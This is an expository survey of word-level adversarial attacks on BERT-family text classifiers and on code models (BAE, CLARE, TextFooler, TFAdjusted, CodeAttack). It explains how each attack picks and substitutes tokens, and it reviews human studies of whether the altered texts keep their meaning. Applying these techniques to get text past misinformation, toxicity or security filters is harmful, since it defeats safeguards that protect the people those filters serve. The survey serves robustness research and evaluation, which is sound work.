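*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) appeared in the same month as BERT-Attack. It ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, and masks the word to be replaced. It can also keep the word and add a mask token to its left or right, where BERT proposes a word to insert. The attack has four versions: replace a word, insert one, do whichever works better at each word, or replace a word and then insert another beside it.

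BAE takes BERT's top 50 proposals and removes stop words and any candidate that lowers sentence similarity below 0.8. A replacement must also have the same part of speech as the original. As in BERT-Attack, the antonym filter applies only to sentiment tasks. Like TextFooler, BAE picks the successful candidate that keeps the text closest to the original. The author told the developers of TextAttack that BAE keeps only whole words and drops sub-word proposals, so it doesn't need to rank combinations.

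The table shows a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy after each attack. The MPQA task is to classify the opinion in a short phrase as positive or negative, and the TREC task is to classify questions by type.

| Dataset | Before | TextFooler | Replace | Insert | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| MPQA | 90.7% | 36.2% | 43.9% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
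| SUBJ | 97.0% | 69.5% | 77.2% | 74.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| TREC | 97.6% | 42.8% | 37.2% | 32.2% | 23.6% | 20.2% |

(The paper has three more datasets, but with only 100 test sentences each.)

Replacement alone was weaker than TextFooler on every dataset here except TREC, but adding insertion makes up the difference. On MR, 24.3% of the sentences were vulnerable to the "either" version but not to replacement alone.

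Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT's proposals may not disturb a classifier built on the same BERT. BERT-Attack's results make this doubtful, since it also used BERT against BERT and usually beat TextFooler. BAE's stricter filters are a likelier reason for its lower success rate. In Hauser and colleagues' tests on AG News, the library's version of BAE required a sentence cosine similarity of at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack required only 0.2. BAE succeeded on 14.3% of articles and BERT-Attack on 79.4%. That version of BAE only replaces words, so these results don't show how well BAE's insertions work.

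The similarity score is also flawed when words are inserted. Replacing and then inserting words gave higher similarity scores than replacing alone, although it changed more of the text. Human judgments did not match these scores. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's evaluation on three datasets, judges gave the correct sentiment for 90% to 96% of the original texts, 84% to 85% of texts with replacements only, and 79% to 84% of texts with both kinds of change. The same judges did find BAE's replacements more natural than TextFooler's. For example, TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE's replacement version was "This movie offers enough delights and surprises".

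### CLARE

CLARE, from September 2020, can also shorten a text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, define three operations, each of which places a mask token and lets a language model fill it:

| Operation | What the mask token does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | takes the place of one word | "fantastic" becomes "amazing" |
| Insert | goes between two words | "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend" |
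| Merge | takes the place of two adjacent words | "New York" becomes "Seattle" |

Merging applies only to noun phrases. A candidate $z$ must have a probability above $k$ according to the language model, and the resulting text $\tilde{x}_z$ must have a similarity to the original above $\ell$. From the candidates that pass, CLARE picks the one that minimizes the target's confidence in the correct label:

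$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\ p_f(y \mid \tilde{x}_z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_{\mathrm{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k,\ \ \mathrm{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell$$

CLARE does this for all three operations at every position and keeps the most damaging operation at each. It then applies the saved edits one by one, starting with the most damaging, until the label changes. BERT-Attack and BAE choose a position before they know what will go there, while CLARE ranks positions by the effect of the actual edit, somewhat as PWWS does. CLARE's language model is a small version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

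These results are for attacks against a fine-tuned BERT on AG News. The original articles have a perplexity of 63, and lower perplexity means more fluent text.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 91 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| CLARE, replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 86 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
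| CLARE, insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 93 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| CLARE, merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 95 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| CLARE, all three | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

Combining the operations helps more than using any one alone. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the minimum probability $k$, the success rate rose to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled to 163 and similarity fell to 0.61. Requiring likely words therefore makes the altered text more fluent, but fewer attacks succeed.

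This comparison is fairer than the one in the BERT-Attack paper, because all the attacks had to pass the same kind of sentence-similarity check while choosing words. BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News was 89% in its own paper and 63% here. The check probably explains only part of the drop. Li, Zhang and colleagues also kept the punctuation, because they had found that BERT is easier to fool without it. They attacked only texts of up to 100 words.

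People then compared CLARE's and TextFooler's versions of 300 news articles. Judges preferred CLARE for closeness in meaning in 56% of responses and TextFooler in 16%. For fluency and grammar, the figures were 42% and 9%. Judges gave the official topic for 68% of CLARE's texts, 70% of TextFooler's and 71% of the originals, so neither attack did much to obscure the topic. However, judges were told to ignore changed names and numbers when comparing meanings. In one baseball report, CLARE had replaced "LOS ANGELES" with "Milwaukee NEXT".

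Insertions keep all the original words but can still change the correct answer. In one MultiNLI example, a woman snaps her fingers and says a magic word, "but nothing happened". CLARE changed this to "nothing unexpected happened", which suggests the spell may have worked. The hypothesis says she became frustrated when the spell failed, so BERT's new answer, "contradiction", is at least reasonable. In another example, CLARE added "Mall" to the name of a clothing shop, and BERT changed its label from "company" to "building".

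### Recent uses

Researchers still use all three attacks to test classifiers. *WADBERT* (2026) ran them, along with TextFooler and a white-box attack, on a system that detects malicious web requests. The system kept between 63% and 84% accuracy.

Masked language models also remain useful for attacking newer systems. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared ways of altering text to attack search systems, generative language models and reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Gradient-guided swaps tended to produce nonsense, while swaps guided by a masked language model were much more readable and still succeeded.

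*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes a newer method that instructs a large language model to replace words with synonyms while preserving the meaning, without using a masked language model. The method makes up to twenty attempts to find a version that the model misclassifies.

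## Human checks of whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Between two and six people checked the altered texts for each of TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack, mostly by giving a label or a general rating. Later teams asked larger groups directly whether the changes had kept the meaning, and got much worse results. These results started a dispute about what a word-level attack has to preserve to count as successful.

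### A different question for the judges

In their April 2020 re-evaluation, Morris and colleagues described four kinds of constraint that an altered text may have to satisfy besides fooling the model, and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Meaning: the text still means the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
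| Grammar: the change adds no errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap: most characters stay the same | heavy misspelling of several words |
| Non-suspicion: the text looks unmodified | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

An attacker does not always need all four. People who download a pirated PDF may not care that someone altered it to get it past a filter, but a person disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar.

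TextFooler and the genetic attack were designed to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid suspicion, so Morris and colleagues tested both attacks on those points. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful altered texts and had ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare each one with its original. The workers saw both passages with the differences highlighted and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Earlier studies, including the one by Jin and colleagues, had asked how similar the two texts were, which is a more lenient question. Morris and colleagues proposed 4 ("agree") as the minimum acceptable average.

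The workers' scores averaged 3.28 for TextFooler's texts and 2.70 for the genetic attack's. In one of TextFooler's failures, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The two averages don't rank the attacks reliably, because TextFooler targeted BERT and the genetic attack targeted an LSTM. The workers also often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer for a text, so the averages are more reliable than the score of any single example.

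Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, a free rule-based checker. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 pairs of texts, LanguageTool found "a" or "an" before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions, as in "a grates, lanky flick".

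Workers also guessed whether individual film-review sentences were real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, while random guessing would have given 50%. They judged 43% of TextFooler's sentences to be real, compared with 81% of the originals.

### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter settings. Workers first judged whether swapping one word for another generally preserves meaning, and the researchers used their answers to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. With this minimum, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate them. At 0.98, the average answer was "agree". They measured sentence similarity with a version of BERT instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder, so this threshold is not on the same scale as TextFooler's. They also rejected any text in which LanguageTool found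 a new error. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, otherwise searches the same way as TextFooler.

These are the results against BERT, with TextFooler first in each cell and TFAdjusted second:

| Dataset | Meaning score, 1 to 5 | Texts with added grammar errors | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 / 4.06 | 52.8% / 0% | 85.0% / 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 / 3.94 | 61.2% / 0% | 93.2% / 5.3% |
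| MR | 3.37 / 4.18 | 28.3% / 0% | 86.6% / 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 26.7% / 0% | 94.5% / 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | 20.1% / 0% | 95.1% / 14.8% |

The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The altered texts were also harder to spot: workers guessed correctly 58.8% of the time instead of 69.2%. Replacing the greedy search with the genetic one made little difference to the success rate, as the first section described, or to quality. Under the stricter constraints, workers gave the two searches' texts average meaning scores of 4.06 and 4.11.

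Morris and colleagues concluded that models are fairly robust to synonym substitution when the attacker must preserve meaning and grammar. But the low success rates are partly due to the thresholds. Requiring a word similarity of at least 0.9 excludes many acceptable synonyms, and Hauser and colleagues later found that people accepted some substitutions with much lower scores. An attacker who could recognise good synonyms directly might succeed more often than TFAdjusted.

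The zeros in the grammar column also understate the errors, because LanguageTool misses many of them. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. These missed errors matter more with a high word-similarity threshold, because other forms of a word often lie closer to it in the counter-fitted embeddings than its synonyms do. TFAdjusted therefore often just changes a word's ending. In one example, it changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films", and BERT's answer changed from negative to positive. The new wording is slightly odd, but the reviewer still clearly dislikes the film, so BERT's new answer is wrong.

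### Ratings of single substitutions

In September 2021, Hauser and colleagues compared four attacks on the same two fine-tuned BERT models, one for AG News and one for Yelp reviews of up to 80 words. They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. Mechanical Turk workers judged individual substitutions instead of whole texts. For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs without context. Five workers rated each of another 100 substitutions in an 11-word excerpt with the changed word highlighted. They used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the meaning is preserved) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

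| Attack | Success rate, AG News | Success rate, Yelp | Rating without context | Rating in context | Accepted in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 64.9% | 92.2% | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

"Accepted" means that the workers' average was above 5, or "somewhat agree".

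All four attacks had average ratings below neutral. PWWS's ratings fell the most when workers saw the context, which fits the earlier finding that most of its WordNet synonyms match the wrong sense of the original word. BAE had the lowest ratings even though it required the highest sentence similarity, so a high similarity score does not guarantee that the meaning is preserved.

The instructions may have made these judges stricter than others. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves a sentence's meaning, so Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that both words can fit the same sentence without meaning the same thing. They also used "good" and "bad" as a test pair and rejected workers who gave strange answers. Judges in studies without such safeguards may have been too generous.

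### From single words to whole texts

An attack usually changes several words. Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if people would accept every one of its substitutions, and estimate the share of valid attacks as follows:

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that changed exactly $i$ words, $N$ is the largest number of words an attack may change, and $q$ is the share of substitutions that people accept. For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to about 6% ($0.24 \times 0.24$) with two words and about 1.4% with three.

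Averaged over the number of words each attack changed, the share of successful attacks that preserve meaning is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. The claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning is based on these figures.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the quality of each substitution is independent of the quality of the others in the same text. In practice, some texts probably contain many words with good synonyms and others very few. If all the substitutions were good in 24% of the texts and all were bad in the rest, 24% of the attacks would be valid, however many words they changed. The true figure for TextFooler could therefore be several times the estimated 4%. The 24% is also uncertain, since it comes from 100 substitutions and could easily be as low as 16% or as high as 32%.

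Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutions aren't independent but think their estimate is too high. One reason they give is that readers who see several changes are less likely to say that the whole text means the same, even if each change is acceptable. The other is that most of the attacks choose the last substitution for its similarity to the original, so the earlier ones are probably worse than average. The second reason holds for attacks that change many words but not for those that change only one, because the last substitution is then the only one. Nearly all of the estimated 4% comes from attacks that changed one or two words, so the estimate may be too low for the texts that contribute most to it.

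Even at 24%, about three-quarters of TextFooler's successes would fail this test. The definition of a valid attack affects the conclusion more than the independence assumption does. One weak substitution among ten makes the whole text invalid, and a substitution that workers rate as neutral on average counts as a failure. This is much stricter than asking people about a whole text, as Morris and colleagues did. Their average rating for TextFooler was close to "not sure".

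Hauser and colleagues also measured how much of TextFooler's success depends on its habit of comparing each new version with the previous one instead of the original. They changed that comparison and then raised the thresholds:

| Minimum word similarity | Sentence similarity (cosine) | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no minimum | 89% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 to the previous version, as in TextFooler | 85% | 90% |
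| 0.5 | 0.88 to the original | 25% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 to the original | 23% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 to the original | 12% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 to the original | 8% | 11% |

Comparing the altered text with the original, at the same threshold, eliminated most of the successful attacks on AG News and almost half of those on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues concluded that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest, and that a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples would be more useful than one of 80% to 90% with nonsensical examples.

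### Attacks written by people

Algorithms may produce poor word substitutes because they don't understand the text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) therefore recruited 43 Mechanical Turk workers to alter IMDB reviews until a fine-tuned RoBERTa model classified them differently. The workers could replace single words but not insert or delete any, and they had to keep the meaning and the grammar. A web page showed them which words most influenced the model's prediction and how each change affected its confidence. They had to try at least 15 rounds of changes per review.

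Mozes and colleagues ran four algorithms on the same 170 reviews. One was the attack by Zang and colleagues (SememePSO), which takes its substitutes from HowNet and improves a group of altered texts at once. A separate set of people then rated the sentiment of each altered review. In the table, "valid success" is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that kept the original sentiment. This figure is approximate because the researchers left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

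| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment kept | Valid success | Queries | Texts with added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 | 56.5% |
| BAE, replacement only | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 | 92.4% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

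People found the task hard. Each worker had four reviews to alter and took almost two hours on average. Workers succeeded on about half the reviews when they had to preserve meaning and grammar, compared with 86% of the time in an earlier exercise without those rules. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the workers under the same rules.

When people fooled the model, they probably often did so by changing the opinion in the review. Raters found the original sentiment in only 58% of the human-altered reviews that fooled the model, compared with 90% of those that did not. Among texts that kept their sentiment, the successful human versions and the algorithms' versions did not differ significantly in how naturally they read.

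This doesn't show that good adversarial examples are rare, because the people made only about 11 queries for each successful, sentiment-preserving text, while TextFooler made 515. The count for people leaves out the queries that the web page used to mark important words. Mozes and colleagues point out that nobody can ask a volunteer to try thousands of versions of a review. They suggest that the rule of replacing one word at a time may be too restrictive even for people, and that attackers who could rephrase whole passages might do better.

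One of their examples shows why TextFooler can do so well here and so badly in Hauser and colleagues' study. In a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies", TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and RoBERTa's prediction switched from negative to positive. The substitution alone reverses the reviewer's opinion, but raters read the whole review and gave its sentiment the lowest possible score, 1.0 out of 5.

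### Larger studies since 2023

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest human study of word-level attacks and covers nine of them. Its 378 participants read altered film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each labelled the sentiment of some texts, guessed whether a computer had altered them, and compared other altered texts with their originals.

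Participants correctly labeled 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. They thought a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts, compared with 21% of the originals. They reported added grammar errors in 41% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in 18%.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. The table compares these results with the attack papers' own label checks and with the share of substitutions that workers in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted. The meaning score runs from 1 (not preserved) to 4 (preserved).

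| Attack | Correct label, attack paper | Correct label, Dyrmishi and colleagues | Meaning score, Dyrmishi and colleagues | Substitutions accepted, Hauser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 92% (MR) | 85.9% | 2.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 88% to 93% (IMDB) | 74.8% | 2.09 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 85% (IMDB) | 71.1% | 2.07 | 7% |
| BAE, replacement only | 84% to 85% (three datasets) | 55.4% | 1.70 | 3% |

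(For TextFooler, the first figure is the share of sentences to which judges gave the same label before and after the attack.)

Both later studies rank the attacks in the same order, whether people judged labels, meaning or single words. The measures differ mainly in strictness. TextFooler's label agreement was not significantly lower than that of the original texts, although its meaning score was about midway between "somehow" and "almost" preserved. BAE's 55.4% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

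In Mozes and colleagues' test, BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of the full-length IMDB reviews, so text length probably matters a great deal. A long review repeats its opinion in many ways, so a few bad substitutions leave most of the evidence of its sentiment in place, whereas the sentiment of a text of under 50 words may depend on a single adjective.

Judges were even harsher about factual claims. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which six teams attacked classifiers that detect misinformation. For the human check, the organisers picked 100 of each team's successful attacks on a fact-checking model that they had trained to resist attacks. At least two annotators judged each text, with the changes highlighted. The automatic similarity score in the table is a model's estimate of how close two texts are in meaning, with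 a maximum of 1.

| Team | Main changes | Automatic similarity | Meaning preserved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | lookalike characters | 0.89 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | characters and words | 0.78 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | lookalike characters and inserted spaces | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | words | 0.68 | 14% |
| OpenFact | words | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | words, including deletions | 0.84 | 7% |

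OpenFact and TextTrojaners came first and second in the contest's automatic ranking, and SINAI came last. The ranking covered five tasks. Fact-checking is probably the hardest for a word-level attack, because changing a year or a name changes the claim.

TextTrojaners published a fuller account of their attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). They report that it succeeded on 97% of the texts overall and on nearly all the fact-checking ones. In the human check, however, 63% of their altered texts had changed meaning and another 30% made no sense. For example, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". They blame the masked language model's substitutes and the option to delete words.

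Large language models may produce better rewrites. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) presents TREPAT, an attack that uses these models to propose changes. In four misinformation tasks, annotators who had a preference judged that TREPAT preserved the meaning better than an older attack in 64% to 75% of cases. These preferences don't establish that either version kept the original meaning.

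### Meaning or label

Critics judge the attack papers by their own stated aims. Jin and colleagues wanted TextFooler's texts to keep their meaning and read naturally, but most of the texts fail to meet that standard. Chiang and Lee also argue that such texts are unsuitable for evaluating a model's vulnerability because they are not reasonable inputs.

The argument for the attacks is that a text can change in meaning and still keep its correct label. If people can still see that a review is negative after "dullest" has become "neatest", a model that calls it positive has made a mistake. On this view, BERT's wrong answers can still be mistakes even though Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% of TextFooler's successes fail to preserve meaning. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, so most of the errors it caused there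 were real.

Both sides can be right because they test different claims. The label standard is suited to measuring how often an attacker can make a model answer wrongly. It requires comparison with people's labels for the original texts, because people mislabel some of those too. By this standard, TextFooler remains a strong attack on sentiment classifiers, but many of BAE's successes on short texts are doubtful.

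To show that a model fails on text that has only been reworded, an attack must preserve the text's meaning. TFAdjusted's success rates of 5% to 15% are better evidence of such failures than TextFooler's 85% to 95%, although TFAdjusted's rates depend on imperfect filters. A change that preserves the meaning can still change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English.

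For entailment and fact-checking, the two standards are nearly the same, because a small change of meaning often changes the correct label. The same applies to technical writing. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on AI systems that review scientific papers, includes an example in which BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", a change that a reviewer would not be wrong to react to.

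An attacker who alters a message to get it past a filter still needs readers to understand it and, in some settings, not to become suspicious. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) applies a standard of this kind to toxic text with altered typography instead of altered words. Its participants consistently recognised the text as toxic in only 21 of the 108 typographic variants tested.

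## The CodeAttack method and text attacks applied to source code

People can usually understand a slightly garbled film review, but a compiler, the program that prepares source code for a computer to run, rejects a function with one misplaced word. Code also has human readers, and *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes code as having a channel for each audience. The formal channel specifies what the computer executes. The natural channel consists mainly of comments and names that programmers choose, which don't affect how the program runs. For example, a programmer who sees a function called "quicksort" knows that it sorts a list without working through its steps.

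A language model receives both channels as a single sequence of tokens and can rely too heavily on the names. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a Python function called "max", which returns the larger of two numbers, and changed only its name, to "sum". CodeT5, a pre-trained model that generates code and comments, then described the function as "Sum of two Terms".

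### TextFooler on a C# function

TextFooler and BERT-Attack don't distinguish between the two channels. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023; first released in June 2022) ran both attacks on code. One of its examples is a C# function that begins "public override void WriteByte(byte b)". The first three words mean that any other code may call the function, that it replaces an inherited version, and that it returns no value. TextFooler changed them to "audiences revoked canceling". The substitutions make some sense in English, since the public can be an audience and to void a contract is to cancel it, but no C# compiler would accept the result.

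BERT-Attack turned the same line into "public override void ; . b)", which removed the function's name. Jha and Reddy's CodeAttack changed only "byte" to "bytes".

### How CodeAttack works

CodeAttack targets models that generate a sequence, such as a translation of a function into another programming language. It needs only black-box access, but that access must include the model's scores for its output tokens.

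The attack first masks each input token in turn and measures how much the output scores fall:

$$I(x_i) = (o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_n) - (o'_1 + o'_2 + \dots + o'_q)$$

Here $o_t$ is the logit of the output token at position $t$, and $o'_t$ is the corresponding logit after the attack masks input token $x_i$. Suppose the model produces three output tokens with logits of 9, 8 and 7, and masking an input token changes these to 8, 3 and 6. That token's influence score is $24 - 17 = 7$. The formula adds the logits instead of averaging them, so a token can also score highly just because masking it makes the output shorter.

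The attack then starts with the most influential token, masks it, and takes CodeBERT's top 50 predictions as candidate replacements. CodeBERT was trained on code, so its predictions are more likely than a thesaurus's synonyms to fit in a program.

Next, CodeAttack filters the candidates by type. It sorts code tokens into keywords (reserved words such as "public"), identifiers, arguments (literal numbers and text) and operators (brackets, arithmetic symbols and punctuation). If $v$ is the original token and $s$ the substitute, the rules are:

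$$C(v) = C(s) \qquad |C(v)| = |C(s)| \qquad |Op(v)| - 1 \le |Op(s)| \le |Op(v)| + 1$$

The first two rules require a substitute to contain the same classes of token as the original, in the same number. "Public" can therefore become "static", another keyword, but not "audiences". The third rule allows one operator more or fewer, a change Jha and Reddy compare to a typo.

The search is greedy and stops when output quality has fallen by a set amount $\phi$, provided the attack has changed no more than 40% of the tokens and the cosine similarity between the original and modified inputs is at least 0.5.

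### What counts as a success

Since the quality of a translation or summary varies by degree, Jha and Reddy compare the model's output with a reference answer $Y$ before and after the attack:

$$\Delta_{drop} = Q(F(X), Y) - Q(F(X_{adv}), Y)$$

For English summaries, the quality score $Q$ is BLEU, a standard measure from machine translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the output's tokens that also appear in the reference, and $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ are the same share for runs of two, three and four adjacent tokens. $B$ penalises outputs shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

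For code, $Q$ is CodeBLEU, normally the plain average of four scores. Two are ordinary BLEU and a version of it that gives keywords more weight. The other two measure how much of the grammatical structure matches and how many of the links between variables match, such as which value each variable depends on.

An attack succeeds if the drop is at least $\phi$, but the paper doesn't give a value for $\phi$. It seems to have been small in some tests, since CodeAttack had a success rate of 73.7% against CodeBERT on summarizing Java functions while lowering the average BLEU score by less than 3 points. Success rates on translation are therefore not comparable to those on sentiment classification, where every success is a wrong answer.

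Graded scores may also make generation tasks look easier to attack than classification tasks. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) reports success rates, averaged over five attacks and three models, of 52% for summarization, 24% for clone detection and 23% for vulnerability detection.

### Results on translation, repair and summarization

Jha and Reddy attacked CodeT5, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and RoBERTa. GraphCodeBERT resembles CodeBERT but also takes a graph of the links between variables as input. RoBERTa was trained on ordinary text. In the repair task, the model receives a Java function with a bug and has to correct it.

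The last three columns give TextFooler first, then BERT-Attack, then CodeAttack. Scores are CodeBLEU for translation and repair, and BLEU for summarization.

| Task and model | Score before | Score after | Success rate | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# to Java, CodeT5 | 74.0 | 68.1 / 63.0 / 61.7 | 28.3% / 75.8% / 89.3% | 2.9 / 5.3 / 2.6 |
| C# to Java, CodeBERT | 71.2 | 60.5 / 58.8 / 54.1 | 49.2% / 70.1% / 97.7% | 1.7 / 5.9 / 1.7 |
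| C# to Java, GraphCodeBERT | 66.8 | 46.5 / 36.5 / 38.8 | 38.7% / 94.3% / 98.0% | 1.8 / 6.7 / 1.6 |
| Java repair, CodeT5 | 61.1 | 57.6 / 52.7 / 53.2 | 58.8% / 94.3% / 99.4% | 2.4 / 15.1 / 2.1 |
| Java repair, CodeBERT | 61.3 | 53.6 / 52.0 / 52.0 | 81.6% / 95.3% / 99.4% | 2.2 / 15.7 / 1.6 |
| Java repair, GraphCodeBERT | 62.2 | 54.2 / 53.3 / 52.0 | 78.9% / 96.2% / 99.5% | 2.2 / 15.7 / 1.7 |
| PHP summaries, CodeT5 | 20.1 | 15.0 / 12.0 / 11.1 | 64.6% / 78.4% / 82.8% | 6.4 / 7.3 / 10.1 |
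| PHP summaries, CodeBERT | 19.8 | 14.4 / 11.3 / 10.9 | 61.1% / 56.5% / 88.3% | 2.9 / 15.8 / 2.6 |
| PHP summaries, RoBERTa | 19.1 | 14.1 / 11.3 / 11.0 | 62.6% / 60.5% / 87.5% | 2.8 / 17.1 / 2.6 |

CodeAttack had the highest success rate in every row and usually changed only two or three tokens in C# functions that average 46 tokens. BERT-Attack lowered the score more than CodeAttack did in three rows, but it changed far more of the code. In the repair task, it replaced about 15 tokens in functions of fewer than 50.

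The size of the drop varies a lot. CodeAttack cut the BLEU scores for PHP summaries by 42% to 45%, but it cut CodeBERT's score for Java summaries by only 17%. Attacks on code repair have the highest success rates in the table but lower scores by only 8 to 10 points, which again suggests a low threshold for success.

CodeAttack also appears to need far fewer queries than BERT-Attack, averaging 21 to 37 for C# to Java translation compared with 164 to 290. However, its counts probably leave out the ranking stage, because ranking the tokens of an average C# function would alone take about 46 queries.

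### How many of the altered programs are valid

Jha and Reddy say that CodeAttack works in the natural channel of code, but keywords, operators and literal numbers belong to the formal channel. The attack's rules allow it to replace a 0 with a 1, or "<" with ">", and either change can alter what the program does. In one of the paper's examples, a loop that began "for (int j = 0; j <" became "for (int j > 0; jj <". The new version is not valid C#, and it refers to a variable, jj, that doesn't exist.

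The datasets contain isolated functions that can't be compiled, so Jha and Reddy asked three people who knew the languages to check the syntax by eye. The three judged 70% of CodeAttack's C# samples, 60% of its Java samples and 76.19% of its Python samples to be syntactically correct. TextFooler and BERT-Attack did worse. The judges probably checked only about 20 samples per language, since 76.19% is 16 out of 21. If so, each figure could easily be off by 20 points.

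Correct syntax is also a low standard. The change from "byte" to "bytes" passes it, but the function will not compile unless the program defines a type called "bytes". (In C#, "byte" is a reserved word and "bytes" is not, so CodeAttack's own rule on token classes should have blocked this change.)

In a further test, the judges rated the altered code 4.14 out of 5 for how well they could understand it and 0.71 out of 1 for consistency with the original. They also labelled 72.1% of a mix of original and altered functions as original. If half of the mix was altered and the judges recognised every original, they labelled about 44% of the altered functions as original. These results suggest that the code remained readable, but they do not show that it still ran, since programmers can often read code that does not run.

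### The reference for the original code

Even when the altered code is valid, the score can penalise a correct output. Jha and Reddy compare each output with the reference answer for the original function, not for the altered one. Suppose the reference translation begins "public void writeByte(byte b)". A model that receives "bytes b" and faithfully copies the new type produces "public void writeByte(bytes b)". Six of the seven tokens match, as do four of the six pairs, two of the five runs of three and one of the four runs of four:

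$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \left(\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 49$$

Copying one altered token into the output lowers the score on this line by 51 points, though it lowers the score for a whole function much less. In the paper's example, the model's translation matched the reference perfectly before the attack, and changing "byte" to "bytes" lowered its CodeBLEU score by 20 points.

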